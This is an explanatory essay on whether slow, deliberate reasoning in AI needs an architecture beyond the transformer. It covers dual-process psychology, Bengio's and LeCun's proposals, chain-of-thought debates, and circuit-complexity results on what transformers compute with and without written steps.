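# Does slow, deliberate reasoning in machines need an architecture beyond the transformer?

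## What does the claim say, and what counts as a new architecture?

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, a neural-network design. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are based on it. These models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they produce an answer by predicting one piece after another. Many forecasts of human-level AI within a few years assume that this design, with better training and small modifications, can produce slow, deliberate reasoning, the kind a person needs for a hard proof or a long plan. Some researchers think that such reasoning, or part of it, needs a different design.

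The assumption has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, developers can train transformers to reason deliberately about problems that fit in their context, the text a model can take in at once. In the strong form, small changes to the transformer are enough for everything human deliberation requires. A model that finds a hard proof from a one-page statement is good evidence for the weak form. It supports the strong form less well, because a mathematician also draws on what she learned from last month's failed attempts, which isn't in the problem statement. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about the strong form.

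### Fast and slow thinking

The vocabulary comes from psychology. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman popularised the contrast between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that most people can recall 3 × 4 but have to work out 47 × 89. The psychologist Keith Stanovich had already used the labels in 1999 as neutral names for two clusters of properties that recurred in other people's theories.

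Stanovich later gave up the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, whereas intuitive processes are many and varied. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2. They also separated the defining features of each type from those that usually accompany them. Type 2 thinking requires working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently using. It also involves "cognitive decoupling", which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs about the world in order to simulate what would follow from it. Type 1 thinking runs automatically once triggered and does not need working memory. Speed, consciousness, rule-following and step-by-step order are only typical correlates. Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 from speed, or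 to blame Type 1 for every bias and credit Type 2 with every correct answer.

Other psychologists doubt that the division is sharp. Some of the critics whom Evans and Stanovich answer see a continuum rather than two kinds, or think that a single process explains the data. Others point out that the listed properties often don't occur together. As *Dual Process Theory* notes, even six two-way contrasts allow 64 combinations, and a strict two-system theory expects only two of them. Evans and Stanovich accept this but reply that it counts only against a theory that treats every property as defining. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, raises a harder problem. He reviewed the evidence for the idea that some responses can be reached only by deliberation, and found no solid support for it. The leading accounts of how people switch from one mode to the other assume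 that idea, so his finding undermines them too. Some evidence against a sharp division also comes from neuroscience. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* cites a study in which intuitive and deliberate judgments of emotional faces activated common brain networks, although this may not hold for tasks as different as proving theorems.

These doubts weaken one simple argument for a new architecture, that machines must have a separate slow system because people have one. They don't show that a transformer is enough.

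To reason slowly and deliberately, a machine would need several abilities, all of which a hard Sudoku puzzle requires. The solver works in ordered steps, because one filled cell settles the next. She holds candidate digits in working memory. She checks each entry against its row, column and box, and when two entries clash, she backtracks to the guess that caused the clash. She also plans where to start and decides how long to pursue a guess before dropping it. Rafael Harth, in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), emphasizes the ability to judge one's own thoughts. Harth thinks relatively few questions need a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, since a good guesser gets most answers in one take, but that human-level AI must be capable of such chains.

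Samiei and colleagues define System 1 and System 2 in engineering terms. A System 1 approach passes the input through a network of fixed depth straight to an output, while a System 2 approach generates a solution as a sequence of steps. They propose testing reasoning by whether a model can solve problems whose shortest solution is more complex than any in its training examples. They argue that more data alone is not enough, because someone can always pose a harder problem.

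### How a transformer works

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. First comes attention, which lets a position in the text fetch information from earlier positions. It works like a lookup in a table. From every vector the network computes a query (what this position is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the content it hands over). The network compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it takes:

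outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to one. The second operation is a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A large model may have 96 such layers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

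To write more than one token, the software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the network and ⊕ means "append". In practice, the software saves work by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache adds no information, because the network could recompute it from the tokens. They compare the process to a person working on a whiteboard problem who loses their memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. The person can still solve long problems if the board holds what they need for the next round.

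The multiplication 47 × 89 shows why each round has a limit. Suppose the model must give the product, 4183, with no working. It writes the leading digit first, but that digit depends on carries from the rest of the calculation. Changing 89 to 85, for example, gives 3995, which starts with a 3 instead of a 4. So the network has to do most of the calculation in its 96 layers before it writes anything. Twenty-digit factors require combining 400 single-digit products instead of four. The longer input gives each layer more positions to work on in parallel, but the network still has only 96 layers.

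If the model instead writes "47 × 80 = 3760, 47 × 9 = 423, 3760 + 423 =" before the answer, each partial result becomes text that the next pass can read at the bottom layer. This matters because information only moves upwards within a pass. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information travels at most L steps through a pass of L layers, while T written tokens give T passes in sequence. If the working takes 20 tokens, a 96-layer model can run the calculation through up to 20 × 96 = 1,920 layers in sequence. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and an ordinary transformer gets more of it by writing out its working.

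A network of fixed depth can still do some long calculations. The 400 single-digit products in the large multiplication are independent of one another, so a network can compute them in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) observes that hard Sudoku puzzles are different because the blanks depend on one another, so extra processors working in parallel don't help much. Complexity theorists have proved results about which problems a single pass can solve, though most of these results depend on standard unproved assumptions.

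### Do written steps count as reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate working, in tokens) before it answers. People disagree about whether this working counts as reasoning, and the dispute mixes questions about minds with questions about how the models work.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a system can reason purely as a matter of behaviour. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. People often use a heuristic without grasping the principle behind it, and we still say that they reason. On their view, a model does part of what human reasoners do when it imitates someone thinking aloud, tries out a path, detects an error and corrects it. But they call the models' reasoning brittle, because it lacks grounding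 and common sense, and they liken it to Kahneman's *fast* thinking, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still deny that the models have System 2.

Kempt and Lavie discuss several opponents, including Felin and Holweg, who in 2024 distinguished computation, a relation between inputs and outputs, from causal reasoning, which starts from a theory of what can and cannot happen. Felin and Holweg argued that models have data but no such theory, so they cannot do strict deduction. Van Rooij and colleagues, also in 2024, offered a proof that rebuilding human-like cognition by computational means is intractable even under idealised conditions. Kempt and Lavie answer both by citing what models do, especially self-correction. This is a fair reply to Felin and Holweg, whose argument implies that models will fail in particular ways. It does not refute the proof, but the proof concerns human-like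 cognition as a whole, and a machine could reason well about mathematics without that.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object on other grounds. They take it as settled that intermediate tokens improve answers, but deny that the text is a logical path to the answer which a reader can follow and trust. Their best evidence comes from transformers trained on mazes together with the working of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, so that a program could check every step the models wrote. Valid working was only loosely correlated with correct paths. They then trained other models on mazes paired with the working for *different* mazes. Accuracy stayed high when all of the working was swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed swapped and correct examples. A model trained on complex mazes also often wrote extremely long working for an empty grid, where the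 solution is trivial, which looks like a failure to adjust the length of its reasoning to the problem.

These models were trained on one narrow task, so the results don't show that the written steps of a general reasoning model contribute nothing. Levy and colleagues interpret the findings to mean that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, whether or not their English meaning describes that computation. That seems right to me as an account of the mechanism, though they take it further than the maze results require.

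Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses about where the reasoning happens: in the written text, in the hidden numerical states behind it, or nowhere in particular, with the gains coming from more serial computation. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a chain of thought, which supports the third hypothesis. Wang still favours hidden states as the default, because experimenters can use them to predict a model's answers before the text reveals anything, and can improve its reasoning by adjusting those states directly. Many of these experiments also changed the amount of computation, as Wang admits, so the ranking is provisional. The ranking matters for design because forcing every result through a written token could be a bottleneck if the reasoning happens in hidden states, whereas any source of extra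 steps will do if the gains come from serial computation.

### What counts as a new architecture

When a model gets better at reasoning, the cause may be its architecture, its training, its inference-time procedure, or the software around it. The architecture is the network's fixed plan of computation. Training sets the numerical weights inside that plan. One training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model's own attempts when an automatic check finds the answer correct. The inference-time procedure determines how many passes the model makes and what happens to the results. The surrounding software is called the harness. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term for everything through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps state, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent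 Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it only for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls.

Engineers can improve a model's answer to 47 × 89 in four ways. They can build a network with a different design, train the existing one on multiplication, change how they run it by letting it write out its working or by taking the most common of twenty answers, or give it a tool that runs Python code. Only the first changes the architecture.

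Liu and colleagues attribute much confusion to treating architecture and inference as the same thing. "Transformers are not serial" and "chain of thought is serial" are both true, though they sound contradictory, because the first refers to a fixed number of passes and the second to a number that grows with the problem. Training and inference also differ in how many sequential steps they take. In training, a 96-layer model can process a passage of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps because the whole text is already available. Generating the same passage token by token takes 3,145,728 steps, or 96 for each token.

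Architectures can depart from the 2017 design to three degrees. A *modified* transformer keeps the stack of attention and feedforward layers but changes something inside it, for example by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens. An *extended* transformer adds a new component, such as an external memory that the network learns to read and write. If the memory is a text file that the harness manages, the architecture is unchanged. A *replaced* transformer has a different core. For example, Mamba, a state-space model, carries a running summary of the past from token to token instead of using attention.

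An architecture that differs more from the transformer does not necessarily reason better. Mamba's update rule lets the network process a whole input in parallel, and Liu and colleagues class Mamba with the transformer as unable to solve inherently serial problems in one pass. The recurrent neural network, which is older than the transformer, escapes that limit because each step depends on the result of the one before. A small change to the transformer can also matter a lot. In the looped transformers of *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), one shared block runs several times for each token, which adds serial depth using familiar parts. People would disagree about whether that makes it a new architecture.

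People who disagree about novelty often draw this line in different places, and some are counting things other than architectures. Samiei and colleagues call for new "architectures and training regimes", and their recommendations include reinforcement learning and search, which can be added without changing the network's design. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), asks how much of a new paradigm human-level AI would need, and lists the transformer (2017) and chain of thought (2024) as separate landmarks in the development of current models. By that count, a new paradigm for reasoning arrived in 2024, but it was not a new architecture, because a transformer that writes out its steps is still a transformer.

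## Why was a new architecture thought necessary, and who disagreed?

In the years before 2024, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, argued that System 2, or slow, deliberate reasoning, would take more than larger networks. Bengio thought networks lacked the right built-in assumptions about how concepts relate to one another. LeCun thought they lacked a model of the world to plan with. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted to add machinery for handling symbols. Their opponents replied that System 2 is only System 1, or fast thinking, repeated, so a network capable of System 1 already had most of what it needed.

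### Bengio: a few concepts at a time

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019, Bengio asked in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough for human-level AI. His slides labelled current deep learning System 1 and future deep learning System 2. He said current systems needed too many examples and made stupid mistakes. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), he also called them "not very robust to changes in distribution", meaning that they do badly in situations unlike those they were trained on.

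Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, connect this weakness to System 2 with the example of a driver. She can chat with a passenger on her usual way home, but at an unexpected roadblock she asks for quiet and thinks. People turn to System 2 in new situations, so a machine without it should do worst in them.

Goyal and Bengio begin their argument for a new design with a theorem that no learning method does well on every possible problem. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a method has to favour some rules over others, a preference called an inductive bias. Existing networks have biases that suit perception. Goyal and Bengio infer that System 2 requires further biases, modelled on conscious thought, and that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient" without them.

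One of these biases is sparsity. The idea is that the concepts people put into words depend on one another only in small groups, so that their joint probability splits into factors:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ f₁(v₁, v₂) · f₂(v₂, v₅) · f₃(v₃, v₄, v₇) · …

Each factor scores how well a few variables fit together. "If I drop the ball, it will fall" makes a strong prediction from very few variables, whereas three pixels of an image are little help in predicting a fourth. A table of probabilities for every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million entries, while 30 factors of three variables each need only 30 × 8 = 240.

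Goyal and Bengio also want knowledge divided into separate mechanisms. In a scene of bouncing balls, for example, each ball follows its own course, and a network needs to consider two balls together only when they collide. They want the mechanisms to be general, so that a rule such as "if X is human and hungry, X looks for food" applies to people the network has never encountered.

Finally, the network should attend to only a few concepts at a time. This idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness arises when specialised parts of the brain share information through a narrow common channel. Goyal and Bengio compare the channel's content to that of a single sentence. Because so little fits at once, a long inference has to take many rounds, which would explain why System 2 is slow and sequential.

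Transformers already rely on soft attention, which Bengio helped develop. In the abstract of his talk, he called it a key ingredient for System 2. But soft attention blends many positions, and Goyal and Bengio wanted a model that selects only a few items and modules at each step and has some way to reason about which modules to combine.

The early evidence was suggestive. Bengio presented a network of recurrent modules that mostly ran independently and exchanged information sparingly, and reported that it generalised better to changed conditions. But on Atari games he compared it with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, rather than a transformer. Goyal and Bengio also describe a small experiment in which A causes B. Two models fit the original data equally well, one built with A causing B and the other with B causing A. When the experimenters changed how often each value of A occurred, the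 first model adapted faster. Its advantage was clearest after 10 to 30 new examples and disappeared with unlimited data.

That result supports a claim about how fast networks learn, which is weaker than one about what they can learn at all. Goyal and Bengio come close to saying so themselves when they describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", accept that more data can make up for weak biases, and allow that scaling might also help close the gap with human thought. Their argument predicts that larger networks will still need far more examples than people do and will do poorly when familiar concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations, but it doesn't establish that a large enough transformer must fail.

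Some of the proposed remedies concerned training rather than architecture. Bengio later wrote that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap", but he partly blamed the practice of training text generators only to predict the next word. He recommended generative flow networks, a training method in which a network builds a graph of concepts one piece at a time. This method changes what the network learns to do and could leave its layers unchanged.

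### LeCun: planning with a model of the world

LeCun (2022) instead compared how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and already knows enough about how objects move to foresee that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to discover that. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun concluded that machines need a world model, an internal simulator that predicts what will happen next, and proposed an architecture built around one.

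The design has two modes, which LeCun compares to System 1 and System 2. In Mode-1, a perception module estimates the state of the world and a policy module goes straight from that state to an action. In Mode-2, an actor module proposes a series of actions a[0], a[1], … and the world model predicts the state that each would lead to. A cost module then scores the predicted states, where a high cost means something like pain or danger:

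s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), F = Σₜ C(s[t])

The actor revises the actions to reduce the total cost F. It can do this efficiently because every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any action would change F. Once the system has found a good plan, it carries out the first action, observes the world again and repeats the process. It can also train the policy module to imitate finished plans, so that skills that once required deliberation become automatic.

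LeCun wanted machines to plan longer tasks at several levels of detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The cook's exact hand movements can't be predicted minutes ahead, but it's easy to predict that the cook will make the batter before flipping the crêpes. The upper level plans in steps of that size, and each step becomes a subgoal for the level below.

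LeCun gave two reasons why scaling up language models would not be enough. The models work on tokens, which suit text but are a poor fit for video, where no one can list all the possible next frames with their probabilities. They also lack hidden variables that the system could vary to explore other interpretations or search for a better course of action. He wrote that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible", which implies that nobody could give a language model a new objective and have it plan towards it.

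Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, add that most machine-learning systems take a constant number of steps from input to output and cannot reason or plan. For a language model, the number of steps is constant only within a single forward pass, so the premise fails once the model is allowed to write out its working. This does not affect the objection about video.

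LeCun called the configurator, the module meant to choose subgoals, the most mysterious part of his proposal, and he left open whether this kind of planning covers all human reasoning. Because the design had not been built, it could not show that existing ones were inadequate. He also suggested using transformers inside the world model, so he was objecting mainly to what language models learn to predict and how they choose what to do.

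In 2020 Hamrick and colleagues tested how much explicit planning helps MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Planning helped most during training. Looking only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go, and simple, shallow searches did as well as complex ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks. A network can evidently learn much of what planning finds, as LeCun's own scheme for making skills automatic would suggest. The dispute, however, is about hard reasoning tasks, the kind on which simple searches did worse.

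### Symbols, and searches that take time

Marcus wanted a larger break with deep learning. According to LeCun, Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that deep learning reasons poorly and so needs hard-wired circuitry for manipulating symbols. Symbols are appealing because a rule stated over variables holds for every value. For example, a program that follows the schoolbook method multiplies twenty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. On this view, networks without such circuitry should keep making mistakes when applying a rule exactly to unfamiliar inputs.

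Bengio wanted the same benefits, including variables and reusable pieces of knowledge, without the symbolic circuitry. His slides list what rule-based AI lacked, such as efficient learning from large amounts of data and a way to handle uncertainty. TechTalks reported that he rejected the label when an audience member called his approach a hybrid of the two traditions. Dawid and LeCun point to the technical obstacle that logical reasoning is not differentiable. A small change in a network's weights doesn't shift a logical conclusion slightly, so the usual training method can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. A model that can run code easily avoids part of the problem, because the software around it can manipulate symbols exactly. Whether that would satisfy Marcus depends on whether the symbols have to be inside the network.

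Another argument for a new architecture, made in 2020, was that a transformer could not search for as long as a brain can. People sometimes stare at a picture for a minute before they see the camouflaged animal, or at a faulty line of code before they see the mistake. One theory is that the brain is searching a huge stock of small models of the world for a combination that fits, with no fixed time limit. The argument was that a transformer might learn to imitate this search, but its fixed stack of layers would capture only perhaps the first tenth of a second. It would also have trouble learning a new scientific concept from one good explanation and retaining it. The author had very low confidence in this argument and later told readers not to assume that the author still held it.

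This argument holds up better for learning new concepts than for search. A transformer can run extra passes by writing more tokens, so its fixed stack of layers does not by itself cut the search short. But writing more tokens does not make a new concept permanent, because the weights stay the same and the explanation is lost once it leaves the context.

### The case that System 2 needs little that is new

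One argument made in 2022 for expecting human-level AI soon was that the transformer's limits were a sign of how much more was possible. For any model, some long division is too long to do in a single pass. Yet GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote stories and working code under that restriction. If so much of what people call intelligence fits into single passes, the argument went, letting a model compute for longer should add a great deal, and it might take no other breakthrough.

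In the discussion that followed, participants applied this to System 2 and argued that deliberate thinking consists of System 1 steps. A person doing long multiplication recalls 7 × 8 at once, writes down the 6 and carries the 5. The process is slow because it has many steps and uses slow storage, such as working memory or a sheet of paper. A forward pass looks much like one of these steps because it is quick and has a fixed length. Models also did far better when users asked them to write out intermediate steps. Participants concluded that anything that helped models carry out longer computations would also give them System 2 abilities, and that large improvements would come soon.

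A further premise, drawn from evolution, was that nobody had identified a special component in human neurons that would explain System 2, and that a brain that grew in particular ways might be enough. This is weak support, because the absence of a new kind of neuron doesn't rule out new wiring, which is the closer analogue of architecture. The premise also treats System 2 as recent. Goyal and Bengio note that crows and their relatives can reason on the spot, which suggests that the abilities are older than language. If so, evolution may have had much longer to build machinery for them.

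The same 2022 argument was that the missing ingredient would be easy to add, by one route or another, not that the transformer was the best possible design. It included a prediction that better architectures would appear, and the view that the transformer dominated largely because it came early and was easy to train in parallel.

### From having the steps to ordering them

Both sides accept that System 2 depends on System 1. Goyal and Bengio write that conscious thought relies on unconscious processing for much of its work and for the candidate ideas used in planning and imagination. The two sides disagree about whether a machine that can perform the individual steps of reasoning already has nearly everything it needs for System 2.

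Being able to perform each step of a reasoning task doesn't necessarily mean a machine can perform the whole task. Every computer program is built from a small set of simple instructions, but a processor that executes each one perfectly still can't sort a list until someone writes the program. Similarly, in Sudoku, checking whether a 7 fits in a cell is easy, and the deliberate part is knowing which cell to try and when to backtrack. Mistakes make this part more important as the work gets longer. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time, so a long chain needs steps that catch and repair earlier mistakes.

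A defender of the transformer can reply that choosing the next step is also a System 1 step, since an experienced solver often just sees where to look. This is plausible, and it means that ordering the steps needn't require a separate module. But it isn't obvious that a language model would acquire this intuition by predicting text. Such training rewards the model for matching the next token that a person wrote, not for choosing a step that leads to the right answer forty steps later. Published solutions also usually leave out the dead ends from which a model could learn to backtrack.

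The proponent of the 2022 argument conceded much of this. Models trained only to predict tokens didn't seem to deliberate on their own. Users could get something similar by changing how they ran the model, but training didn't operate across several steps, so it couldn't directly reinforce deliberation. The proponent still expected many designs with something like goals to develop deliberate thought, because it is useful for so many tasks.

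A commenter agreed that System 1 and System 2 probably had no major architectural difference, and thought they differed in training instead. People seldom learn reasoning from pairs of questions and correct answers. They have to work out for themselves what a better response would have been, and even "good job!" works as a reward only because the brain has learned to treat it as one. The commenter doubted that existing architectures could learn this at any scale.

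The commenter's diagnosis is more convincing than the doubt that accompanies it. If the difference lies in training, the obvious remedy is to train the same network differently, and showing that a transformer couldn't benefit would take a separate argument. The machine also doesn't need to learn what praise means if an automatic check can supply the reward, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. The commenter's problem remains for tasks that have no such check.

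### Where the predictions differ

The two camps agreed about most of what the models of 2022 could do but disagreed about what would happen next. The table lists their expectations, some of which they implied but did not state.

| What to observe | If System 2 needs a new design | If it needs more steps and suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| The same network, trained to reach correct answers over many steps | Small gains, mostly on familiar kinds of problem | Large gains, including checking and backtracking |
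| More time to think | Accuracy soon levels off | Harder problems become solvable |
| Familiar concepts in new combinations | Failures persist as models grow | Failures become rarer without new modules |
| A goal given only when the model is running | The model can't plan towards it | The model plans by writing and judging possible steps |
| Modular or world-model networks given equal data and computation | A clear advantage over transformers | A modest advantage at most |

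Changing the training while keeping the network fixed is the most direct test, because it separates the two explanations. Success would refute the claim that transformers can't deliberate about problems that fit in their context, but failure would be weaker evidence, since a better training method might still work. Testing a model on new combinations is harder than it looks, because if it was trained on much of the internet, its training data may already include them. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles partly to avoid this. Even if every result in the table favoured the transformer, it might still be unable to learn something lasting from a single explanation.

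## What can a transformer compute when it writes out its steps?

The 2022 argument that System 2 needs little that is new assumed that a network can do far more in many passes than in one. Theorists have since proved versions of this assumption for idealised transformers, though some of the proofs also depend on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

A puzzle with cups illustrates most of the results. Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Someone reads out a list of n swaps, such as "exchange the cups in places 1 and 2", and the question is where each cup ends up. The swaps 1–2, 2–3 and 1–5 turn ABCDE into BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. The order of the swaps matters, because 1–2 followed by 2–3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, but 2–3 followed by 1–2 turns it into CABDE.

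### One pass through a fixed stack

Complexity theorists measure how well a problem splits into parallel work by asking what circuit could solve it. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes something simple, such as AND, OR or NOT. Its depth is the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to the serial depth of the computation. The theorems about transformers mostly use these classes of problem:

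- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. A gate may read any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are true.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to log n. The same limit applies to the number of gates, but each gate reads at most two inputs.
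- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P. Most theorists believe that all three are different.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which is just enough to point to any position in the input: 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. It works because constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can multiply two numbers and add up n numbers at once, as attention has to. Each layer can therefore be written as a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a fixed number of them keeps the depth constant.

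With two cups, the puzzle is in TC0, because the network only has to determine whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Similar but more elaborate shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody knows one for five. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is NC1-complete, meaning that a simple, constant-depth translation turns any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five cups. (Any rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so the result still holds when only swaps are allowed.) If a transformer could solve the five-cup puzzle in one pass for every n, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

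The natural way to work on the cups in parallel is to merge neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps combine into a single rearrangement, as do the next two, and so on. Merging in pairs until one rearrangement remains takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers stays fixed.

The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the length of the list, and a 96-layer network has room for twenty in principle, so the theorem doesn't show that a large model must fail on any list a person could type. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limit concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily on short ones.

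Other problems in P seem much harder to split up. For example, checking whether a set of facts and if–then rules leads to a contradiction may take a long chain of deductions, each depending on the one before. Theorists expect the depth needed for such problems to grow much faster than log n, so a single pass should run out of layers sooner as n grows.

### Has anyone settled the conjecture?

No proof that TC0 and NC1 differ, or that they are the same, seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Any older statement about what is unproved in complexity theory needs checking, because AI systems resolved so many of the field's questions that autumn. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) singled out three of the results in theoretical computer science: a proof of the unique games conjecture, a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very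 little memory, and a faster way to multiply matrices. None of the three separates TC0 from NC1. In November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but this doesn't separate TC0 from NC1 either.

Most theorists would still bet that TC0 and NC1 differ, but such bets look a little less safe now that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems take. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the cup problem would no longer be evidence of a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. The if–then rules problem would still be out of reach in one pass, unless TC0 also equalled P.

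One limit on transformers has been proved without relying on a conjecture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. In a single pass, it can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the threshold gates. Mathematicians proved long ago that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. So this transformer can't track even two cups once the list of swaps is long enough.

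### What written steps add

Suppose instead that the model writes down the arrangement after every swap: BACDE, BCADE, ECADB. It needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap to produce the next one. This is the same small task at step 3 and step 3,000, and a shallow network can do it.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts allow:

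| Written steps, for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve | Steps when n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | 0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory | About 10 |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups | About 1,000 |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | About 1,000,000 |
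| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Depends on the power |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues explain this by counting the possible chains of thought. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. In their model, a transformer limited to a logarithmic number of steps therefore stays within TC0.

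A linear number of steps is enough for the cups because a finite-state machine can solve the puzzle. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Here it needs 120 states, one for each possible arrangement of the five cups. A linear number of steps is still too few for problems that take an ordinary computer much longer than n² time, because an ordinary computer could reproduce the transformer's whole process in roughly n² time.

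The proof for larger numbers of steps shows how a transformer could imitate any program. Each token records one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The network adds up the machine's past moves to get its current position, then looks for the last time the machine was there to find out which symbol is on the tape.

Attention computes an average, but the construction needs a sum. Place 7 therefore appears as 7/100 at step 100 and as 7/200 at step 200, and the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a layer-norm hash. For place x at step i, the hash turns the pair (x/i, 1/i) into a vector of length one that depends only on x, so attention can match the same place across steps.

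This construction uses idealised attention, which divides all its weight equally among the best matches. It also needs a small change to the standard normalisation of vectors between layers. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Each token is the output of one gate, and attention fetches that gate's inputs from the text. The transformer needs only a fixed number of bits for each number it stores, which is more realistic than letting precision grow. But the proof stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position, so it allows a different network for every input length.

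Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time in most of the tests, no better than picking one of the five at random. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well even with few layers. Their training also gave them more information, which could explain their advantage, so Li and colleagues trained another group to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models still failed to compose the rearrangements, although they coped with adding moderately long sequences of numbers modulo 7, a counting problem in TC0. These results match the theory's predictions.

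The tokens also have to carry intermediate results from one step to the next. In an older experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its working did no better than one that answered directly. Li and colleagues point out that their theory explains this, since a dot carries no intermediate result. Some of the experiments Wang reviewed did find that filler tokens helped. If the theory is right, they helped by giving the model more positions to compute on in parallel, because dots fixed in advance add no serial depth.

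### What Turing-completeness shows

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine with an endless tape could. The first proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, from 2019, relied on assumptions such as numbers of infinite precision. One such number can hold an unlimited amount of text, but no real network can store memory this way. In later proofs, the memory is in the tokens the transformer writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises the results by saying that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

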